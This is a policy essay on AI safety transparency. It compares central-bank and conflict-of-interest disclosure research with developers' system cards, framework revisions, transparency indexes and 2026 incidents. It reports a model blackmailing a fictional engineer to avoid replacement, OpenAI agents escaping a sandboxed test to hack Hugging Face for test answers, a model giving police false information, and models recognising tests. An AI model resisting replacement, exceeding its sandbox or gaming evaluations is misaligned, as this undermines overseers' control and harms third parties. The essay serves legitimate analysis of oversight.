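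Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply but raised another problem. A central bank also learns from markets, and the more it shapes what investors believe, the more it "will see merely its own reflection". Warsh made the same complaint twenty years later. In such cases the public and private signals share errors, which the original model had ruled out. In one of their examples, a bank did better by ignoring some of its information than by publishing its best estimate, though Svensson noted that publishing the best estimate worked better under the assumptions he found most sensible. Gosselin, Lotz and Wyplosz (2006), in *How Much Information Should Interest Rate-Setting Central Banks Reveal?*, added that a bank reveals something whenever it sets an interest rate. Once they allowed for this, full transparency was often best.

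Most readers of a system card have almost no information of their own about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so by Svensson's argument, the card should help them. The danger is greater for readers with good private information. A hospital that has tried a model on thousands of its past cases may have learned much more than it could from the developer's score on general medical questions. If it follows the score anyway because it expects other hospitals to, and the score is misleading, they will all make the same mistake. Morris and Shin also point out that people who rely on public information have less reason to gather their own, so the hospital might not run its test.

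Shared errors are probably a more serious problem for AI. An outside laboratory that reuses a developer's tests may seem to confirm the developer's results independently, but if the model recognises those tests, both sets of results will be wrong in the same way.

### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts changed

From the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped the rate-setting committee's meetings to help write the minutes. Committee members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of past meetings had survived. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, warned that publishing such records would reduce the meetings to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve nevertheless agreed to release the transcripts five years after each meeting.

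Researchers can therefore compare what the same officials said before and after they knew that outsiders would read it. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) did this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studying 19 members over the four years on either side of the change. They expected publication to have two effects. Members might prepare more carefully, which economists call discipline, or avoid standing out, which is conformity.

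The researchers looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. Members first took turns giving prepared views on the economy. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded. In this second part, members spoke about 30 percent more words after 1993, but in fewer, longer turns.

The table shows how much members changed, as a percentage of the average before publication. The newcomer columns show how much more or less newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

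| | All members, economy | All members, policy | Newcomers, economy | Newcomers, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | (−10%) | −16% | (−6%) | −34% |
| Questions | (−3%) | −29% | (−3%) | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

Comparing newcomers with veterans gives better evidence, because a recession or a new fashion in economics would affect everyone, but newcomers had more reason to worry about their reputations. Relative to veterans, newcomers quoted more figures and covered a wider range of subjects than before when they discussed the economy. When they discussed policy, they asked fewer questions, kept to narrower subjects and were less likely to speak in ways that suggested disagreement with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that disclosure had led to both discipline and conformity.

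To judge which effect was stronger, the researchers measured how much each member influenced what colleagues went on to discuss. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that their extra preparation was useful. The researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

The evidence for discipline is weaker because newcomers may have been quoting more figures anyway. When the researchers repeated their analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by a similar amount, though the result was not statistically significant. The study also measured how officials talked, so it cannot show whether they set interest rates better.

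Charles Calomiris (2020), an economist writing in the *Cato Journal*, thought that members of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee were negotiating their disagreements outside its meetings to avoid embarrassment. The Federal Reserve's governors, who work alongside the chairman in Washington, cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 but only four in the next twenty years. The presidents of its regional banks cast 72 over the same period. The timing of the governors' decline fits the release of the committee's transcripts, but the committee's membership also changed, so the transcripts may explain only part of it.

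If AI developers' staff respond in the same way, publishing test results and written reasons should encourage careful preparation, but publishing the internal debate behind them could discourage dissent. A tester who expects a journalist to read the meeting notes may not say that an important test was badly designed. This is a good argument for OpenAI's rule against Apollo publishing unconfirmed remarks by employees, who would probably say less without it. A five-year delay like the Federal Reserve's would also protect discussion, but an AI developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

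### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Publication made Federal Reserve officials more careful about how they looked, but an adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may become less careful because the client has been warned. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

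The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value to an estimator. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

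| Average | Shared interests | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

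Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated about twice as much when the conflict was disclosed. The estimators they advised discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough, and their errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount their suggestions. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

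The jars were a poor test in one respect, because people tended to guess too low and inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were more scattered. Cain and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four local houses, with each estimator paired with the same adviser throughout. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand about $255,000. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports further studies of both explanations.

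Other researchers have struggled to find the same effect. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deception and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not think disclosure made deception more acceptable. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledged that laboratory results conflict, but argued that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Real advisers are often biased without realising it, so their clients would find it harder to judge how much to discount their advice. This is a reasonable criticism of the experiments in which disclosure worked, but it does not show that disclosure usually makes advisers worse.

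An AI developer has a conflict of interest because it sells the model it assesses. It might feel freer to advertise the model for medical or legal work after warning in a system card that the model makes mistakes. No experiment appears to have tested this. Developers also have more to lose than anonymous students, since a false claim can bring bad publicity or a legal penalty. The warning is probably more likely to affect sales staff, who can assume that customers have read it, than the researchers who write the card.

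Readers may also give a developer too much credit for admitting a problem. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) suggested that people take an adviser's admission of a conflict as a sign of honesty. In the experiment, people discounted the advice more when advisers also had to say that the law required the disclosure. California could easily apply this finding by making developers state at the top of each transparency report that the law requires the report.

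### The blackmail headlines

Honesty can also bring a developer bad publicity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to assess in detail whether its models might pursue goals that their developers did not intend. That assessment included the blackmail test.

The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) did not mention a test. The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer, without indicating that the engineer was fictional. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave a rate of 84 percent. The headline of IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* did mention a test, but the article said that the model had threatened "engineers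 who tried to deactivate it".

Anthropic's staff had invented the engineer, the emails and the threat of deactivation, and had designed the scenario so that the model could either resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. Quartz quoted a more careful statement from the card, that every version tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself. The 84 percent was the rate of blackmail in a situation built to provoke it, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter such behaviour.

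The articles were mostly fairer than their headlines, and people who read them could learn roughly what had happened. Nolan called the test fictional in the opening summary, and PC Gamer's writer soon cautioned readers against panic. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the emails were fictional and that the model had tried less drastic steps first. The result was also newsworthy, because a model that blackmails people under any conditions could be dangerous in some jobs.

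Some technical readers enjoyed the candour. *System Card* (Willison, 2025), a post on a software developer's blog, recommended the document for its "particularly spicy notes" and compared it to good science fiction. The headlines also did no obvious damage to Anthropic's business, which grew quickly over the following year. The company might have grown even faster without them, but any harm was small enough for Anthropic to keep publishing alarming results. A developer with a weaker reputation might be less willing to take the risk.

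### Whether testing less makes a developer look safer

The headlines could have given the impression that Claude was unusually prone to blackmail. But when Anthropic tried similar scenarios on other companies' models the following month, many of them also resorted to blackmail. Their developers had escaped the bad publicity in May because they had not reported such a test.

Suppose two models each have ten dangerous faults. One developer's tests find eight of them and the other's find two, and both developers publish everything they find. Readers who count the reported faults will think the first model is four times as dangerous. They could correct the mistake if they knew what share of each model's faults the tests had found, but nobody knows how many faults a real model has.

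The first developer still has good reasons to test, because it can fix eight faults before they hurt anyone and may avoid an accident that would do far more damage than a bad headline. But these benefits come later and are hard for outsiders to see, while the headlines appear in the week of the launch.

Publishing fewer results can also postpone awkward questions. Gallagher describes Google's February 2026 update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, then that Google had done more and found the updated model safe to launch. Google published a new model card a week later, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have tested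 Deep Think thoroughly, but readers had no new results to criticise during that week.

Requiring every developer to run some of the same tests would remove part of this advantage. An outside body could choose the tests and publish all the results together, so a reporter who read that one model had attempted blackmail could check whether the others had too. Developers might train their models to pass, so the testers would need to keep some scenarios secret and replace them often.

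### Pressure to find nothing

A developer that runs every test may still be tempted to interpret the results generously. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, wrote when explaining why the company had dropped its commitment to pause that the framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). If Anthropic had decided that a model was too capable for its safeguards, it might have had to slow down while its competitors continued.

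Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He was defending the new policy, so he had a reason to emphasise the old one's faults, but he had little to gain from suggesting that the company's past judgements might have been biased. Such pressure can affect decisions even if nobody lies. If a test gives an ambiguous result, staff can run it again, ask for more evidence or slightly reinterpret the threshold. Each choice may be defensible, but a company with billions of dollars at stake will probably make more of them in its own favour.

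The stricter the consequences a framework imposes when a model crosses a threshold, the more tempted the developer's staff will be to report that it hasn't. A framework that imposes no consequences gives staff no reason to distort the result, but it also gives the public little protection.

Someone who would not lose from a delay could decide instead of the developer. METR partly filled this role when it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in the summer of 2026, but it could not overrule the company. Applying the same thresholds to every developer would also reduce the pressure to avoid reporting a dangerous capability, because a company that reported one would be less likely to lose ground to a rival with an equally dangerous model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave competition as a reason for dropping the commitment, telling *TIME*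 that the company could not bind itself alone while others were "blazing ahead".

### Details that help attackers

Some information is dangerous to publish even if the developer is honest. A detailed account of what a safety filter misses could show criminals how to get past it. Charnock and colleagues add that a model with harmful goals could use information about its developer's safeguards to evade them. They also worry that rivals might speed up their AI research if one company revealed it was moving much more computing power to its own.

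Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, a developer could tell the public how often its monitoring failed in a test but explain only to assessors how the testers defeated it. Charnock and colleagues accept that some facts, such as how long a company's models work without human supervision, would still embarrass the company. These facts may also be commercially sensitive, so if a company omits them, readers cannot tell whether it was protecting its secrets or its reputation.

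## Whether published commitments are complete and stable enough to check

Even an expert with unlimited time can check a developer's safety claims only if the developer has published enough evidence. To hold the developer to a promise, the expert also needs to know the promise's current wording and how it has changed. A group of university researchers has scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. In September 2026, Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often developers revise their safety frameworks without saying what they changed.

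### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main AI model, such as whether the company has disclosed the size of its training data. Each satisfactory answer earns one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions about the resources that go into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then correct mistakes or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

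A company can earn a high score by disclosing a lot, even if its practices are poor. A full description of careless safety tests would earn the same points as a full description of careful ones.

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

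*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same questions as the 2023 index, but the researchers asked companies for the answers instead of searching for them. It reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44, only 7 points higher than in 2023.

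Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Other additions were less informative. Several companies said they had not used outside workers to prepare training data, and OpenAI's only addition was about detecting AI-generated content. Still, the companies evidently had plenty of information they were willing to publish once asked, which supports the case for requiring disclosure.

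According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but the two years' scores are hard to compare. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, making some stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. These four averaged 21.5, and without them the overall average would have been about 49. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the new criteria in its text but not in its headline.

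Better evidence of a decline comes from what particular companies stopped publishing. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Stanford has apparently not published a 2026 edition of the index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader survey of the field, repeats the finding that transparency fell in 2025.

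### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect society. They earned 15 percent of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, compared with 69 percent for their rules on acceptable use. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data and that competition discourages them from describing their computing power.

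The gaps in what companies disclose about testing matter more for accountability. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, even an expert cannot tell how impressive a high score is, because a model may answer a question it has seen from memory.

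Disclosure was worse for risk testing. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the models. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat a risk test, and no company published enough to repeat tests of its safeguards. Some of the missing details could help an attacker, but that does not explain why companies omit them for tests of bias or false information.

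IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model had cost about $10 million in total, so it probably had fewer secrets to protect than a company at the frontier. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. Middling scores are roughly what one would expect if these companies disclose mainly to look responsible.

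Outsiders may also struggle to find information that is already public. For the six companies that did not submit a report in 2025, the researchers and an AI agent each searched for the answers. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. A lay reader who cannot find a test result therefore has little chance of knowing whether the company withheld it or published it elsewhere.

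### Cards that came late or not at all

Google and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the Biden White House they would publish reports on all significant new public models. As Transformer points out, the promise arguably did not require them to publish a report on the day of release, so Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results without clearly breaking the promise. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the early release experimental. British lawmakers still questioned the delay, according to Stanford HAI.

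OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But in both cases the company decided whether its own promise applied, and outsiders had no agreed definition of "experimental" or "frontier" they could use to challenge that decision. California's SB 53 has since partly addressed this problem by defining which models need a report and requiring the report when the model comes out.

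### Counting silent revisions

A reader who has found the current version of a safety framework may not know what the previous one promised. Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

A commitment could stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, move to another document or appear for the first time. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

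Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, which might be a list of changes or a blog post. A change was announced if someone who read only that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but did not explain how it had changed. If the account did not mention it even in that general way, it was silent. Zhu calculated two rates:

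strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's April 2026 update to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a small example. It contained five material changes. The company's written summaries identified three, mentioned the subject of a fourth without saying in which direction it had changed, and left out the fifth. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which counts both the fourth and the fifth, is therefore 40 percent, and the lenient rate, which counts only the fifth, is 20 percent. But Anthropic also published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. If the redline counts as part of the company's account, both rates fall to zero.

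The table shows the eight revisions for which Zhu traced every change and the developer had published an account other than a redline.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
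| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu left them out of both rates. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71 percent and the lenient rate 43 percent.

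### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If they are included, the share falls to just under half. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75 percent figure falls to 70 percent.

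Developers mentioned weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that it had become stronger. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to every twelve months and described the change as "adjusting the update cadence". Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI development, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in the new version of the framework. The threshold now refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider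 to tell when a model has crossed it.

In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The new version left outside testing to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its list of changes.

Meta gave a better account of one of its most important changes. It stated plainly in its list of changes that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so readers don't have to compare two long documents to find the change. Meta was less open in early 2025, when it replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones without exceeding them.

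### How reliable the count is

Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Other runs of Claude repeated the work as a check, but no second person coded the changes. The results mostly matched on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less often on whether a developer had announced a change or only partly announced it.

That distinction greatly affects one of the results. In an earlier round of Zhu's coding, the strict rate was 67 percent and the lenient rate was 53 percent. After Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the strict rate fell to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell to 30 percent, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate is more stable only because it counts a vague mention as silence.

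The rates also depend on how finely a framework is divided. If a developer rewrites a paragraph containing three commitments without announcing the changes, Zhu counts three silent changes, though a reader might see one. When Zhu counted by section instead, and treated a whole section as announced if the developer had announced any change there, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

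There is no similar figure for bank contracts or privacy policies, so AI developers may be no worse than other companies. Zhu also warns that a silent change does not prove concealment, because the employees who write these accounts may just describe the changes they worked on and care about. But a reader who relies on the account is equally misled whether or not anyone intended it.

### A duty to list every change

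SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the European Code of Practice requires a log of how and why the framework changed. A developer can meet either requirement with general statements like Microsoft's. Even a long explanation can be incomplete. Anthropic's account of its largest revision ran to about 14,000 words but identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. Zhu proposes that developers should also have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker.

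A redline would satisfy the proposal, but a plain list of weakened commitments would help the public more. The redline of Anthropic's April 2026 update marked 15 groups of edits, six of them purely editorial, and did not indicate which edits weakened a commitment. A lay reader could understand an entry such as "we used to do this every six months and will now do it every twelve" without reading the other edits.

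Developers would still decide which changes were material, and one that wanted to hide a change could call it editorial. However, anyone with both versions could prove that the developer had left it out. Listing changes would take little work, since the people who rewrite a framework already have both texts.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. By October 2024, it had softened this promise by allowing temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance if the required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. The policy still required Anthropic to pause training in some cases until its security was good enough.

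Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that commitment too. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable" for one company acting alone, and that the industry would have to deal with the remaining risks together. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find models safe gives another reason for the change.

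Anthropic openly gave up the pause, and Zhu counts that change as announced. The new policy also added 26 commitments and requires a risk report every three to six months, like those METR reviewed. A promise Anthropic will keep may be worth more than a stricter one it would abandon under pressure. But the pause was supposed to apply even when it put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and the new condition removes it when competition makes that disadvantage greatest.

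Anthropic is the only developer in Zhu's study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. The changes it failed to mention include dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moving its commitments on security audits into its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

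Gallagher objected that SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, which is vaguer than the voluntary policy. A company has an understandable reason to keep the two apart, since it risks a penalty for breaking anything in the compliance framework and may make more ambitious promises if they are voluntary. But a member of the public who reads the voluntary policy could easily assume that California can enforce it.

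Anthropic's compliance framework has its own list of changes, which SB 53 does not require. The list covers four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the host website by the time Zhu collected the documents. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check that against the earlier texts.

### A threshold with a number and a threshold without one

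In August 2025 xAI published one of the easiest safety commitments to check. It said it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time, according to Gallagher.

xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for writing code. Honesty may indeed matter less in a tool that completes a line of code than in one that gives medical advice. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

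Because xAI's rule included a number, a lay reader could compare 71.9 with 50 and question the company. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, allowing for a margin of security. Even an expert would struggle to show that xAI had broken this promise. The company published no account of the revision.

Google's rule calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but it never included a numerical threshold. That made it harder to settle whether the February 2026 Deep Think update needed new evaluations. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which the company had already evaluated. Gallagher suspects that it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, then unreleased, because Google launched that model a week later.

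Outsiders cannot tell whether Google followed its framework, because they do not know which model was running or what the company found in its additional safety tests. OpenAI and its critics had a similar argument over the wording of its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Grades from an outside panel

Most people will never compare two versions of a framework, so a simple grade from someone who has studied them could be useful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives each company a letter grade. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

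| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies scored higher for sharing information than overall, which is some evidence that a company can be relatively open without convincing experts that it is safe. The report also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It urges Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0.

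The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated could reasonably object to both, but they are only two of the 37 indicators, and the institute did not choose the grades.

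The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out exactly why Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their letter grades, since a more lenient panel might have raised every grade. The panel also had to rely largely on the companies' own documents, whereas health inspectors in Los Angeles could inspect kitchens themselves. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify individual company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

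## What happens to a developer when a disclosure reveals a failure

A low grade from the Future of Life Institute may embarrass a developer, but no customer, court or official has to act on it. In 2026, three specific failures became public. OpenAI appeared to have broken its own safety framework, OpenAI's models hacked another company, and one of Anthropic's models sent the police false information about a murder.

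### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had probably broken SB 53, a California law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

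OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It published that report, with the interpretation that exempted the model from the safeguards, when it released the model.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model could work alone. It relied on indirect tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks without help. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler agreed. Gallagher also points out that OpenAI wrote in the safety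 report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". OpenAI conceded only on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

Publication quickly brought the dispute to public attention, but it has apparently not led to an official ruling on who was right. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the promise and the evidence, and Fortune covered the dispute within about a week of the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office has apparently announced no action over the model since.

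A fine would not have hurt OpenAI much. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum per violation with the company's $730 billion valuation. The equivalent for someone with $100,000 would be about 14 cents. An official ruling could have mattered more, because it would have shown every developer how strictly California interprets these frameworks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that should have had no internet access. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

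OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not realise it had lost control until the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later.

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

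California could still use older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month and sued the company on November 16. The suit relies on the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans all misleading business practices. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

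The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, someone who had read everything OpenAI published would have known about only a third of them. Outsiders learned the larger number because an official had the power to ask. OpenAI may have thought the undisclosed incidents were too minor to report, but outsiders could not have judged that.

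Even that power had limits. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations. OpenAI told Boone that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI company had found the same problem. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the second claim some support, since it also covers incidents involving Google, Anthropic and Meta.

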